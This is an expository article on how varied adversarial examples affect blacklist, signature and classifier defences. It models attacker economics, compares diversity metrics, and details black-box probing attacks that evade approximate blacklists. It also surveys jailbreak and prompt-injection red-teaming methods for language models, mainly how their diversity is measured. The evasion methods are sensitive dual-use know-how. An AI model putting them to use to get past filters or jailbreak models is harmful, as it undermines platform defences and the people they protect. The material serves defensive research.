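# Diversity of adversarial examples and its effect on filtering and detection defences

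## Why attackers vary their inputs

Email providers, antivirus companies and social networks use classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, to detect spam, malicious programs and images that break their rules. An adversarial example is an input that someone makes or alters on purpose so that a model or filter handles it wrongly, such as a spam message worded so that it lands in the inbox. An attacker can reuse an adversarial example only until the defender blocks it, so finding many different ones lets the attacker continue after some are blocked. An attack family is a set of different inputs that come from one method and serve the same purpose, and its members are called variants. Attack diversity is how much the members of an attack set differ from one another, under a stated measure of distance.

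Research on image classifiers usually requires the altered input to stay close to the original. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, includes this condition in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which describes adversarial examples as resembling the original sample but changing the model's prediction. This condition mostly doesn't apply to attacks on security filters. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) points out that early attacks on spam detectors could change every character of a message, and that large and small changes have the same security impact because a machine cannot tell them apart. Attackers can vary their inputs widely, as long as the message can still sell something or the program still runs.

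Attackers were varying their inputs well before the research literature took shape. In 1990 Mark Washburn wrote 1260, the first known polymorphic virus. A polymorphic virus changes the form of its code from copy to copy while doing the same thing, so a scanner looking for a fixed sequence of bytes has little to match. Spammers misspelled the words that filters penalised and padded their messages with innocuous ones, and in 2004 two groups of researchers showed that such changes fool the linear classifiers then common in spam filters. Around 2007 some spammers moved their text into images and added random noise to defeat the software that read it. Attackers often still use simple methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked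 or blurred their images without using mathematical optimisation.

### What the attacker sees

In *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) simulate Seed-Explore-Exploit attacks under assumptions that fit most security filters. The attacker knows which features the classifier reads (for a spam filter, roughly the words of English) but not the type of model, its parameters or its training data. The attacker sends inputs through the same channel as any customer and learns only whether the filter accepted or rejected each one. Attacks that work from this feedback alone are called decision-based attacks. The attacker can send only a limited number of probes, inputs meant to gather information, before running out of resources or drawing attention. For the probing to be worthwhile, the attacker must then send far more attack inputs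 than probes.

A defender may discover that an input is adversarial after accepting it, through a complaint, a human reviewer or the damage itself, and block it from then on. The attacker typically learns of the block only when the input stops working.

How much the attacker loses at that moment depends on the kind of filter. An exact blacklist stores known bad inputs, usually as hashes (short fingerprints computed from the content), and blocks anything identical to an entry. It hardly ever blocks a legitimate input (a false positive). But changing one character of a bad input gives it an entirely different hash, so the entry no longer matches.

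An approximate blacklist blocks any input within a set distance (the matching radius) of an entry. It relies on approximate matching, which Breitinger, Guttman and colleagues describe in *Approximate Matching* as a way to find digital objects that resemble or contain one another. A wider radius blocks more variants per entry but also more legitimate inputs, so false positives limit how wide the defender can make it.

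A signature is a pattern, such as a byte sequence or a regular expression, that an analyst writes to match every member of a family. The *signature* entry in NIST's security glossary gives the example of a binary string in a virus. One signature can remove a thousand variants if they all contain the pattern, but an attacker who can rewrite that part can evade it.

A stateful detector compares each query with earlier queries. It is meant mainly to detect the search for an adversarial example, since an attacker closing in on one tends to send long runs of nearly identical inputs.

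A learned classifier is also a filter, fitted to examples of good and bad inputs. It can block an input unlike anything on a blacklist, but it also blocks some good inputs and lets some bad ones through. The defender can retrain it after an attack, but that requires labelled examples and takes much longer than adding an entry to a blacklist.

### How long an input lasts

Suppose the attacker has one input that the classifier accepts, and the defender keeps an exact blacklist. After each use, the defender notices the input with probability $p$ and blacklists it. The chance that the input survives $n$ uses is $(1-p)^n$, and the expected number of uses, counting the one that gives it away, is

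$$1 + (1-p) + (1-p)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{p}.$$

At $p = 0.1$, the average is 10 uses, but more than half of such inputs last no more than seven.

If the attacker has 200 inputs that the filter cannot link, blacklisting one does not affect the others. Used one after another, they last for about 2,000 uses. This total is also much more predictable relative to its mean, which would matter to someone who runs spam as a business. A single input lasts for a mean of 10 uses with a standard deviation of about 9.5, while the 200 together have a standard deviation of about 134 around a mean of 2,000.

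Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, worked out a more general model for stockpiles of software exploits. They define the Stealth $S$ of a resource as the chance that it survives a use, which here is $1-p$, and its Persistence as the chance that it survives a period in which nobody uses it. For an owner who uses the resource at every opportunity, their formula for its value reduces to

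$$V = \frac{G}{1-wS},$$

where $G$ is the average gain per use and $w$ discounts later gains. Without discounting ($w=1$) this is $G/p$, the result above. With $w=0.9$ and $p=0.1$ it falls to about $5.3\,G$, because much of the input's life lies in a future that counts for less. As a benchmark for Stealth they cite an average duration of 312 days for zero-day attacks, which exploit software flaws not yet publicly known. Read as a constant risk, that is a $p$ of roughly 0.3% per day.

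Persistence matters a good deal for a stock of variants, because at any moment most of them have yet to be used. If the defender retrains the classifier and closes the weakness they all depend on, the unused variants stop working. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of this at each use, the expected total for the 200 inputs drops from 2,000 to about 860, and adding more variants cannot raise it above 1,000.

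This result, though, depends mostly on the assumption that the filter cannot link the variants. Suppose instead that they fall into tight clusters of $m$, and that one entry in an approximate blacklist blocks a whole cluster. Then $K$ variants give $K/(mp)$ uses. With 200 variants in clusters of 20, the attacker gets 100 uses. With all 200 inside one matching radius, the attacker gets 10, the same as with a single input.

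Or suppose the overlaps are looser, and each new entry has a 10% chance of catching any given variant that remains. The defender then needs about 30 entries to clear the set, which gives the attacker about 300 uses. Doubling the family to 400 adds only about 60 uses, because each entry also removes about a tenth of the added variants. The number of variants therefore matters little by itself. If a filter checks links, one entry can block ten thousand differently worded messages that all link to the same shop.

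The model leaves out at least one advantage of variety. It holds $p$ fixed, but repetition should raise $p$, because a thousand identical messages probably attract more notice than a thousand different ones.

### What variety costs

Every new variant has to come from somewhere, and under accept/reject feedback it often comes from probing. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, write the attacker's bill as

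$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\cdot c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $Q_{\text{total}}$ counts all queries and $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ counts those that the classifier labels as bad. The base cost $c_0$ is tiny. The cost of a flagged query is not, since it can lead to a throttled or suspended account. When they ran five existing attacks against an image classifier, between 50% and 84% of the queries drew the very label that the attack was trying to avoid.

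Meta restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let users upload 1,000 photos to an album. From published platform rules like these, researchers guess that one flagged query is as bad for an attacker as 1,000 to 10,000 unflagged ones. Their attack, designed to avoid flags, typically needed 79 flagged queries to find one adversarial example against a commercial detector of sexual images, compared with 172 for the attack it improved on. At seven violations per account, an attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25.

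At the lower rate, an attacker who searched from scratch for each of 200 variants would make 15,800 flagged queries and use up more than 2,200 accounts. If each variant then lasted 10 uses, that would be about eight flagged queries per use. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even one such search would probably be noticed, because a few hundred bad queries are enough to alert a defender, who can respond with rate limits, block lists and human review.

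That estimate is on the high side, because attackers can use what they learn from probing the classifier's boundary for many variants. They can also build inputs against a substitute model and hope that these work on the real one. This requires no flagged probes, though Debenedetti and colleagues note that such transferred attacks succeed less often.

Variety tends to lower the success rate, because an input close to a known success will probably succeed, while one far away is less certain to. In Sethi and Kantardzic's simulations against linear classifiers, the more varied of two methods got past the filter about 91% of the time and the more cautious one about 98%. A loss of that size makes little difference in the small model. Even if half of the 200 variants fail outright, the other 100 still give 1,000 uses.

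A less obvious drawback of varying inputs is that the defender learns more about the family. The 2,000 uses in the model come with 200 discoveries, each of which gives the defender another confirmed example for writing a signature or retraining a classifier. An attacker who reuses one input reveals only that example.

### When one input is enough

Attackers do better to reuse an input when they can gain what they want before the defender responds. Sethi and Kantardzic describe attacks with little variety as easy to block once the defender reacts, but well suited to a quick strike before then. If a blacklist takes an hour to update, the chance that any one use is noticed hardly matters during that hour. A spammer who sends a thousand messages a minute can deliver 60,000 copies of the same text in that time.

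The stakes also affect how many different inputs an attacker needs. Axelrod and Iliev find that when the stakes never change, as for a criminal using stolen credit card data, the best policy is to use a resource as soon as possible and for as long as possible. An owner whose resource will soon expire anyway should also use it at once. Waiting is better when using the resource would probably make it unusable afterwards, it would stay usable if saved, and large prizes are rare. An attacker waiting for a rare, large prize needs an input that works when the opportunity comes. One or two spares are a sensible precaution against a patch, but 199 would be mostly wasted effort. Much the same holds for someone with a universal jailbreak, a prompt strategy that gets a language model to help with many kinds of request that its developer trained it to refuse. If the attacker wants a particular set of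 answers, they keep those answers even if the prompt is later blocked.

There is evidence that real attackers often prefer to reuse exploits. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, consider criminals who attack large numbers of machines through known software flaws. Engineering an exploit for a new flaw has a high fixed cost, while keeping an old one running costs almost nothing. As owners install patches, the number of vulnerable machines decays as $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the patching rate. The attacker pays for a new exploit only when the old one no longer earns enough, which in the model takes more than 100 days with ordinary discount rates.

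The model was tested on two million attack signatures that Symantec's security products had recorded on more than a million machines over up to three years. After a first attack, about 800 days passed before a machine was more likely to receive an attack on a new flaw than on the old one. The data contain only attacks that the products detected, so the most inventive attackers are the most likely to be missing.

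Attackers can reuse an old exploit while varying the input that carries it. Allodi and colleagues describe obfuscation as part of maintaining an exploit. It changes how malicious code looks without changing what it does, and software can do it in minutes. The mass attacker therefore keeps one expensive exploit and varies its appearance. Allodi and colleagues add that their model would need revising if defenders widely deployed detection that could identify any variant of the same attack. New obfuscation would then no longer help the attacker evade detection, and the attacker would have to pay for a new exploit much sooner.

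## Measuring how varied a set of attacks is

In the model above, an attacker with 200 variants got between 10 and 2,000 uses, depending on how many variants one blacklist entry could block. To predict where a real attack set falls in that range, a defender needs a measure of how much the attacks in it differ. Researchers use many such measures, and which of two sets counts as more varied often depends on the measure.

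### Measures for numerical data

Classifiers for spam or network traffic usually read an input as a list of numbers, its features. An attack is then a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and the usual distance $d$ between two attacks is the straight-line distance. Sethi and Kantardzic score a set of attacks $x_1,\dots,x_n$ in three ways, counting only the attacks that got past the filter. They compute the standard deviation around the mean $\mu$,

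$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2},$$

and the mean distance from each attack to its $K$ nearest neighbours,

$$D_{\text{KNN}}=\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{K}d\big(x_i,\text{NN}_j(x_i)\big),$$

where $\text{NN}_j(x_i)$ is the $j$-th nearest neighbour of $x_i$ and $K$ is 5 in their experiments. They also find the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points, and divide its length $L$ by the number of links:

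$$D_{\text{MST}}=\frac{L}{n-1}.$$

They report all three because each leaves something out. The standard deviation describes overall spread, so a few outliers can raise it a lot, and it doesn't show whether the points bunch together. In two of their synthetic examples, each with 100 points in a plane, the standard deviations differed by only 0.002, but the mean distance to neighbours was 0.071 in one and 0.017 in the other.

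Neighbour distance has the opposite weakness. If the points form tight clusters, moving the clusters further apart doesn't change the neighbour distance, because each point's nearest neighbours are in its own cluster. Tree length does increase, but the tree needs only one link to join two clusters, so in a large set the gap hardly affects the average link length. With two clusters of 1,000 points each, a gap of length 1 adds about 0.0005 to the average.

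### Two sets of six attacks

Suppose each attack is a single number between 0 and 1. Set A is 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.98, 0.99, 1. Set B is 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.

| Measure | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Neighbour distance, K = 1 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Neighbour distance, K = 3 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Spanning-tree length per link | 0.20 | 0.20 |
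| Blacklist entries needed at radius 0.05 | 2 | 6 |

A is more varied by standard deviation and by mean pairwise distance. A and B tie on the tree measure, because in one dimension the tree runs from the lowest point to the highest. B scores much higher on neighbour distance at $K=1$, but A scores slightly higher at $K=3$ because each point in A has only two others in its cluster, so its third neighbour is at the far end of the line.

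An approximate blacklist with a matching radius of 0.05 can block all of A with two entries, one at 0.01 for the lower half and one at 0.99 for the upper half. In B no two attacks are within 0.05 of each other, so the defender needs six entries. If the defender notices each use with probability 0.1, as before, A gives the attacker about 20 uses and B about 60.

A set with many duplicates can have the highest possible average pairwise distance. Among sets of six points between 0 and 1, three copies of 0 and three copies of 1 reach the maximum of 0.60, yet an exact blacklist needs only two entries to block them all. *Measuring Diversity* (2024) proposes as an axiom that a collection with duplicates should not score higher than a more varied one without them. Average pairwise distance and diameter (the largest distance between any two members) both violate this axiom.

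### The covering number

The last row of the table is the covering number. For a set $X$, a distance $d$ and a radius $r$, it is the size of the smallest group of members that has every member of $X$ within $r$ of it:

$$N(X,d,r)=\min\{|C| : C\subseteq X,\ \text{every } x\in X \text{ has some } c\in C \text{ with } d(x,c)\le r\}.$$

This definition takes the centres from the set itself, as does *How Much Space Has Been Explored?* (2021), whereas some others let them lie anywhere in the space. Choosing centres from the set suits a blacklist, whose entries are attacks that the defender has caught.

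The result depends heavily on the radius. At a radius below 0.01, A and B both need six entries, and at 0.2 they both need two. B is harder to block than A only when the filter's radius is between those values.

The covering number is based on the assumption that the defender catches the most useful variants first, but in practice the defender catches them in whatever order they arrive. Every newly caught variant is more than $r$ from all blacklist entries, since otherwise the filter would have blocked it. So the blacklist cannot exceed the packing number, the largest number of members that are all more than $r$ apart. At a radius of 0.015, A has a covering number of 2 and a packing number of 4. A defender who catches 0 first still has to catch 0.02.

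*How Much Space Has Been Explored?* uses the packing number to measure how much of the range of possible molecules a chemical database covers. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, object that such measures require choosing a threshold. The objection is fair in chemistry, but for a filter with a matching radius, that radius already serves as the threshold.

Finding the exact covering number of a large set is slow because it means searching through combinations of possible centres. The usual shortcut is a greedy procedure, which picks the centre that covers the most of the set, then repeatedly picks the one that covers the most of what remains. *Covering compact metric spaces greedily* (2017) analyses this procedure for general distances.

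If attackers could use the whole feature space, no practical blacklist could cover it. *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (2025), a paper on choosing panels by lot, gives an upper bound on the covering number of an $m$-dimensional unit cube, which is the number of balls of radius $r$ needed to cover it. The bound grows as $(1/r)^m$. If a filter measures distance by the largest difference in any one feature, and each blacklist entry blocks inputs within 0.05, ten entries cover a single feature that ranges from 0 to 1, but ten such features require ten billion. Real attackers can use only the much smaller part of the space where the filter accepts the input and the attack still works.

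Whatever the radius, $d$ has to be the distance the filter uses. A spam message translated into Portuguese shares hardly any words with the original, so a filter that compares words needs a new entry for it, though one that compares meanings across languages may not. Variety under any other distance matters only to the extent that it correlates with variety under the filter's distance. When the filter is available, the most reliable test is probably to blacklist one variant at a time and count how many of the others the filter then blocks.

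### Words and meanings

Much of the work on jailbreaks measures variety with general-purpose text scores instead. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts the words and short phrases that a text shares with reference texts. *Texygen* (2018), a platform for comparing text generators, introduced Self-BLEU, which compares each text in a set $S$ with all the others:

$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\text{BLEU}\big(s,\,S\setminus\{s\}\big).$$

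A low Self-BLEU score means that the texts share little wording, so researchers often report 1 − Self-BLEU as a diversity score. Computing time grows with the square of the number of texts, and *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) describes the metric as too slow for large collections.

Self-BLEU depends only on wording, so ten paraphrases of one request can score as more varied than ten different requests in the same jargon. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite harmful test prompts in the voice of a character. When every prompt used the same expert character, such as a political strategist, the diversity score was 0.55 to 0.58, compared with 0.59 without characters. The rewritten prompts were about as far from their starting points as before, but they shared the character's vocabulary. A filter that looks for words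 could use that overlap, so the lower score is informative for that kind of filter.

To compare meanings, researchers use embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. With $\phi_i$ as the embedding of text $i$, the mean pairwise cosine distance is

$$D_{\cos}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\frac{\phi_i\cdot\phi_j}{\lVert\phi_i\rVert\,\lVert\phi_j\rVert}\right).$$

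Wording and content can vary separately. For *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020), crowd workers wrote some sets of replies that differed in both wording and content, and others that differed only in wording. A measure of wording diversity should score both kinds of set about the same. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found low agreement between measures of wording and measures of content, and noted that a random collection of sentences can look diverse on both. An attack generator that produces nonsense would also score well, which is a good reason to exclude failed attacks, as Sethi and Kantardzic do.

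Diversity scores also depend on what each attack is compared with. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) reports embedding diversity for several jailbreak methods that start from a list of plain harmful requests. Prompts from CodeChameleon, which disguises requests with a form of encryption, scored 0.75 when compared with the original requests but only 0.29 when compared with one another. For GPTFuzzer, which mutates templates written by people, the scores were 0.91 and 0.65. A template can make every prompt very different from its original request while leaving the prompts similar to one another. The comparison among the prompts is the one that matters for a blacklist.

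Mean pairwise distance is the most common way to summarise embeddings, despite the problem with sets like A. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested it along with 20 other measures. They built sequences of datasets in which only one property increased: the number of groups, the evenness of their sizes, or the separation between them. They checked whether each measure put the datasets in the right order. Mean pairwise distance did well on simulated points, but its average correlation with the right order was only about half as high on sentences from Wikipedia, and they advise against using it.

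They recommend measuring the number of groups, which is closest to what a blacklist has to deal with, by the total length of the spanning tree or by the Chamfer distance (neighbour distance with $K=1$). Both are closely related to the measures that Sethi and Kantardzic chose in 2017. The results also depended on the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance was weak at detecting added groups with two of the three meaning-based models they tried. Rankings from Wikipedia sentences may not hold exactly for jailbreaks, which are often longer and stranger.

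### Counting strategies

Two prompts can differ in wording and meaning and still rely on the same trick, such as asking the model to play a character. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, therefore sort prompts into a grid by 14 categories of harm, such as violent crimes or privacy violations, and by attack style, such as role play or slang. Coverage is the share of cells that contain an attack. The QD-Score, a standard measure in this kind of search, adds up the quality of the best attack in each filled cell, where quality is a guard model's confidence that the target's response is unsafe. Their method for training attack generators improved coverage by about 28% and the QD-Score by about 26% over earlier methods.

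The grid gives a new category of harm the same weight as a new style, but a filter may respond to only one of them. A detector that recognises role play could block a row of 14 cells with a single rule. A single cell can also hold hundreds of prompts that are too different for an approximate blacklist to match to one another.

Counts also rise with the number of attacks collected. *CoFiBreak* (2026), which trains a generator of multi-turn jailbreaks, corrects for this with rarefaction, a method from ecology. It shuffles each generator's successful attacks 80 times and averages how many distinct strategies have appeared after a given number of successes. At equal numbers of successes, its generator used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many strategies as SEMA, a competing generator, depending on the target model. The embedding score did not show this difference.

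Counting strategies does not measure how evenly an attacker uses them. *ASPIRE* (2026), a system for testing AI agents, reports the Gini–Simpson index, $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of successes in category $k$. This is the chance that two successes drawn at random belong to different categories. If 95 of 100 successes come from one category and the other five each come from a category of their own, the index is about 0.10, although six categories are present. *ASPIRE* also reports Shannon entropy, $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, because it gives more weight to rare categories.

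All of these measures depend on who drew up the categories. *AutoPI* (2026) acknowledges this. It builds prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads) from a catalogue of techniques and uses the same catalogue to count the techniques in the successful ones, so a high count could reflect how it made and labelled the attacks. As a check, it compares attackers using embedding measures that don't involve the catalogue, with the same number of successful attacks from each.

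A language model can also be asked to rate the diversity of a set. *Reverse Constitutional AI* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines such a rating with embedding distance to score toxic responses, though not attack prompts. A judge model can account for differences that have no category yet, but its ratings depend on its instructions and don't correspond to any matching radius.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) measures the variants' union coverage, which is the share of test requests for which at least one variant succeeds. If two variants each succeed on 40% of requests, their union coverage is 40% when they succeed on the same requests and 80% when there is no overlap. The measure helps a developer decide which weaknesses to fix first, but one filter rule might stop both variants even if they succeed on different requests.

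### Effective numbers

Ecologists often describe the diversity of a habitat by an effective number of species, which is lower than the actual number when a few species dominate. Friedman and Dieng extend the idea to items that are partly similar. Their Vendi Score starts from a similarity function that equals 1 for identical items and 0 for completely different ones. The similarities between all pairs of $n$ items form a matrix $M$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ of $M/n$ are never negative and add up to 1, like the shares of species in a habitat, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

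$$\text{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big).$$

It equals $n$ when the items have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical.

The user can choose a similarity function that behaves like a filter. With $\exp(-d^2/2r^2)$ and $r=0.05$, similarity is almost zero at a distance of a few radii, and the scores are about 2.3 for set A and 6.0 for set B, close to the covering numbers. With the much broader function $1-d$, the scores are 2.1 and 2.9, so B still scores higher, but by much less.

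The Vendi Score can also understate the work a defender faces. For a set of 95 copies of one message and five unrelated messages, a blacklist needs six entries, but the score is about 1.3 because the copies dominate. Which figure is more useful depends on the attacker. If the attacker sends messages from the set at random, blocking the common one stops 95% of them. If the attacker moves on to whatever still works, the defender has to block all six. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the score with a parameter $q$ that sets how much common items count relative to rare ones. This set scores 6 at $q=0$ and 1.1 at $q=2$. But $q=0$ treats near-duplicates as fully distinct, so set A would also score 6.

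Some effective numbers are averages in disguise. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes each jailbreak by the building blocks it combines and computes

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_v w_v\big)^2}{\sum_{u,v}w_u w_v\,\rho_{uv}},$$

where $w_v$ is the weight of jailbreak $v$ and $\rho_{uv}$ is the number of blocks that $u$ and $v$ share divided by the number that appear in either. With equal weights this is 1 divided by the average similarity, so it can go wrong in the same way as mean pairwise distance. Applied to the two sets with similarity $1-d$, the formula gives 2.0 for A and 1.6 for B. The leaderboard also removes any block common to all the jailbreaks before comparing them. That makes sense for telling attacks apart, but a defender writing a signature would want exactly the part it removes.

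### Other meanings of diversity in image attacks

Research on image classifiers also uses the term "input diversity", but for variety in the temporary versions of an image used while building an attack. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) wanted images built against one classifier to fool others. The usual attack repeatedly makes small changes that increase the classifier's error, and it tends to find changes that work only on that classifier. At each step, with probability 0.5, Xie and colleagues randomly resized the image and padded its edges before working out the next change. For images built against the network Inception-v3, the success rate against a related network, Inception-v4, rose from 14.8% to 35.5%. The method still produces one adversarial example per original and does nothing to make the finished examples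 differ from one another.

*Adversarial Transformation Networks* (Baluja and Fischer, 2017) was an early report of variety among finished images. Baluja and Fischer trained neural networks to alter any image so that a classifier would assign it to a chosen class. One network darkened the lines on the tarmac around a space shuttle to get "zebra", and another speckled a dog's face with orange dots to get "volcano". They judged the variety by eye, from a page of pictures, and suggested that it might help attackers get past detectors trained on more uniform attacks.

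One of their networks, though, added nearly the same faint piece of a soccer ball to every image. The resulting images still differed greatly because the originals did. A blacklist that compared whole images would need many entries to cover them, while a detector that looked for the piece of soccer ball might need only that one pattern.

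## Probing a classifier for varied attacks, and what a blacklist stops

In 2017 Sethi and Kantardzic tested how much variety helps an attacker against an approximate blacklist. They built two attack methods that use 1,000 accept/reject answers from a classifier to generate thousands of different inputs, and ran both against classifiers for ten datasets. They stored one batch of these inputs in a blacklist and counted how many of the next batch it blocked. The blacklist blocked nearly half of the inputs from one method and, on most datasets, none from the other.

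### Seed, explore, exploit

Both attacks follow the Seed-Explore-Exploit scheme. Sethi and Kantardzic scaled each of the $d$ features to lie between 0 and 1, so every input is a point in a $d$-dimensional cube. In the seed phase the attacker finds a point that the classifier accepts and, for one of the attacks, also a point that it rejects. Against a spam filter, the accepted point could be a message from the attacker's own inbox. In the experiments the attacker found seeds by submitting random points, which took fewer than 50 tries on average on every dataset.

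In the explore phase, the attacker uses the probing budget to learn which parts of the cube the classifier accepts. In the exploit phase, the attacker uses those results to generate as many attacks as needed. The two attacks differ mainly in the explore phase.

### The anchor-points attack

This attack collects accepted inputs, called anchor points, and generates new inputs near and between them. At each step the attacker picks an anchor point at random, adds random noise to every feature and submits the result. If the classifier accepts the result, it becomes another anchor point.

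The amount of noise adapts to the answers. On probe $i$, the standard deviation of the noise is

$$R_i = R_{\min} + (R_{\max}-R_{\min})\,\frac{a_i}{i},$$

where $a_i$ is the number of probes accepted so far. Sethi and Kantardzic set $R_{\min}=0.1$ and $R_{\max}=0.5$. If the classifier has accepted half of the probes, the search radius is 0.3, and if it has accepted nearly all of them, it is close to 0.5. An attacker who keeps succeeding therefore takes bigger steps and finds more varied anchor points, while one who keeps failing stays close to what has worked.

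To make an attack, the attacker picks two anchor points $x_A$ and $x_B$, adds a little noise to each, and takes a random point on the line between them:

$$x = \lambda\,(x_A+\varepsilon_A) + (1-\lambda)\,(x_B+\varepsilon_B).$$

Here $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per feature. The mixing step is a convex combination and comes from SMOTE, a standard technique for adding artificial examples to a class that has too few.

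Mixing works especially well against a linear classifier, which accepts everything on one side of a flat boundary. Every point between two accepted points is also accepted, so a mixture can fail only if the added noise pushes it across the boundary. A decision tree can accept two separate regions and reject the region between them, so some mixtures will fail.

### The reverse-engineering attack

The other attack uses its probes to find the boundary. The attacker picks one accepted point $x_L$ and one rejected point $x_M$. The boundary passes somewhere between them, so their midpoint is a reasonable guess at its location. The attacker then moves from the midpoint in a random direction perpendicular to the line joining the two points, so that the probes spread along the boundary.

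To get such a direction, the attacker draws a random vector $v$ and removes the part of it that points along $x_0=x_L-x_M$:

$$v_\perp = v-\frac{\langle v,x_0\rangle}{\langle x_0,x_0\rangle}\,x_0, \qquad x_S=\frac{x_L+x_M}{2}+\lambda\,\frac{v_\perp}{\lVert v_\perp\rVert}.$$

The step length $\lambda$ is random, up to 0.25. The attacker submits $x_S$, adds it to the accepted or rejected points depending on the classifier's output, and repeats with a new pair.

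The attacker uses 1,000 labelled points to train a surrogate, a stand-in for the defender's classifier. Sethi and Kantardzic always used a linear surrogate. The attacker can query it as often as needed without sending the defender anything. The attacker runs the anchor-points exploration against the surrogate, generates attacks by mixing, and checks them locally. These checks let the attacker add much more noise in the exploit phase, with a standard deviation of 0.5 per feature instead of 0.1.

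### How often the attacks got through

Seven of the datasets are ordinary classification tasks, such as telling handwritten zeros from eights or judging credit applications. The other three come from security and cover spam emails (Spambase), network intrusions (KDD99), and mouse movements that distinguish people from bots (CAPTCHA). For each dataset, the attacker had 1,000 exploration probes and generated 2,000 attacks, and Sethi and Kantardzic averaged the results over 30 runs. The defender used a linear support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side.

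| Dataset | Features | Probes accepted while collecting anchor points | Success, anchor points | Success, reverse engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 50% | 98% | 95% |
| Cancer | 10 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Digits08 | 16 | 63% | 96% | 93% |
| CAPTCHA | 26 | 92% | 99% | 97% |
| KDD99 | 41 | 91% | 99% | 93% |
| Qsar | 41 | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Theorem | 51 | 67% | 97% | 87% |
| Spambase | 57 | 50% | 93% | 71% |
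| Sonar | 60 | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Credit | 61 | 71% | 98% | 80% |

On average, 97.7% of anchor-point attacks and 91.2% of reverse-engineering attacks got past the classifier. The reverse-engineering attacks were more varied on every dataset and by all three of the study's diversity measures.

Reverse engineering did worst on Spambase, where its success rate also varied widely between runs (standard deviation 20 percentage points). Most Spambase features are heavy-tailed, with values close to zero for nearly all emails and very large values for a few. An attacker who spreads probes evenly between 0 and 1 therefore puts most of them where there are hardly any real emails. On Credit and Theorem, the defender's classifier was only 79% and 72% accurate, which suggests no flat boundary separates the classes well. More probes helped on all three datasets. The success rate rose to around 85% with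 about 1,500 probes, and further probing added little.

The attacks also worked against other kinds of classifier, though less reliably. Averaged over the ten datasets, anchor-point attacks succeeded 83% of the time against a decision tree and about 90% against a random forest (a large set of trees that vote). Reverse-engineering attacks did worse, at 62% and 73%, because their linear surrogate approximates a tree's boundary poorly. Both attacks usually failed against a decision tree on Spambase, succeeding only 8% and 11% of the time. That tree relied on a few key features, and noise spread evenly over all 57 features mostly missed the values it tested for.

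Sethi and Kantardzic also attacked models they had trained through Google's Cloud Prediction service, without knowing what type of model Google used. Both attacks succeeded every time on Spambase and KDD99, and 97% to 99% of the time on CAPTCHA.

Measured by flagged queries, as Debenedetti and colleagues propose, these varied attacks require very few rejections each. On the two datasets where the classifier rejected half of the probes, the attacker received about 500 rejections while producing 2,000 attacks, or one for every four. The image attack described earlier received 79 rejections for a single adversarial example, though its task was harder because the image had to keep its content.

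### The blacklisting experiment

For the blacklist test, the attacker first submitted 2,000 attacks. Sethi and Kantardzic assumed that the defender eventually identified all of them and put them in an approximate blacklist. The attacker, unaware of this, generated another 2,000 from the same exploration results. The blacklist blocked a new attack if it was within $0.1\sqrt d$ of any stored one. The radius scales with $\sqrt d$ because distances grow with the number of features, $d$, so a fixed radius would be relatively large on Diabetes and very small on Credit.

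On average, the blacklist stopped about 45% of the anchor-point attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It stopped no reverse-engineering attacks on eight of the ten datasets.

A simple formula helps in reading these figures. Once the probing is over, the attacker draws every attack independently by the same procedure. Let $q(x)$ be the chance that one draw lands within the matching radius of a new input $x$. All $m$ blacklist entries miss $x$ with probability $(1-q(x))^m$, so the chance that at least one matches is

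$$1-(1-q(x))^m.$$

With 2,000 entries, a 45% chance of a match corresponds to a $q$ of about 1 in 3,300. If every anchor-point attack had that same $q$, doubling the blacklist would raise the blocked share to about 70%. But perhaps 45% of the attacks fall in crowded regions, where some entry nearly always matches, and the rest are far from any likely entry. Doubling the blacklist would then block few additional attacks. The average is the same in both cases, so a defender deciding whether to keep collecting entries could plot the blocked share as the blacklist grows to see which one applies.

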